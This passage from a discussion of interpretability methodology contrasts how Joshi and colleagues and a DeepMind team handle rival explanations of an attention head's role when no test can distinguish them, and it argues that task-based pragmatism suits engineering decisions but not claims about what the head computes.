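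Joshi and colleagues and the DeepMind team disagree more about what to do when no available test separates two explanations. Joshi and colleagues would report all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well and claim only what those explanations have in common. The DeepMind team would ask whether the difference matters for a task, and if they couldn't find a task that tested the idea, they would move on to another project. The DeepMind team's approach is reasonable for an engineer deciding whether to remove an attention head, but not for someone who wants to say what the head computes, because two explanations that are equally useful today may assign it different roles.
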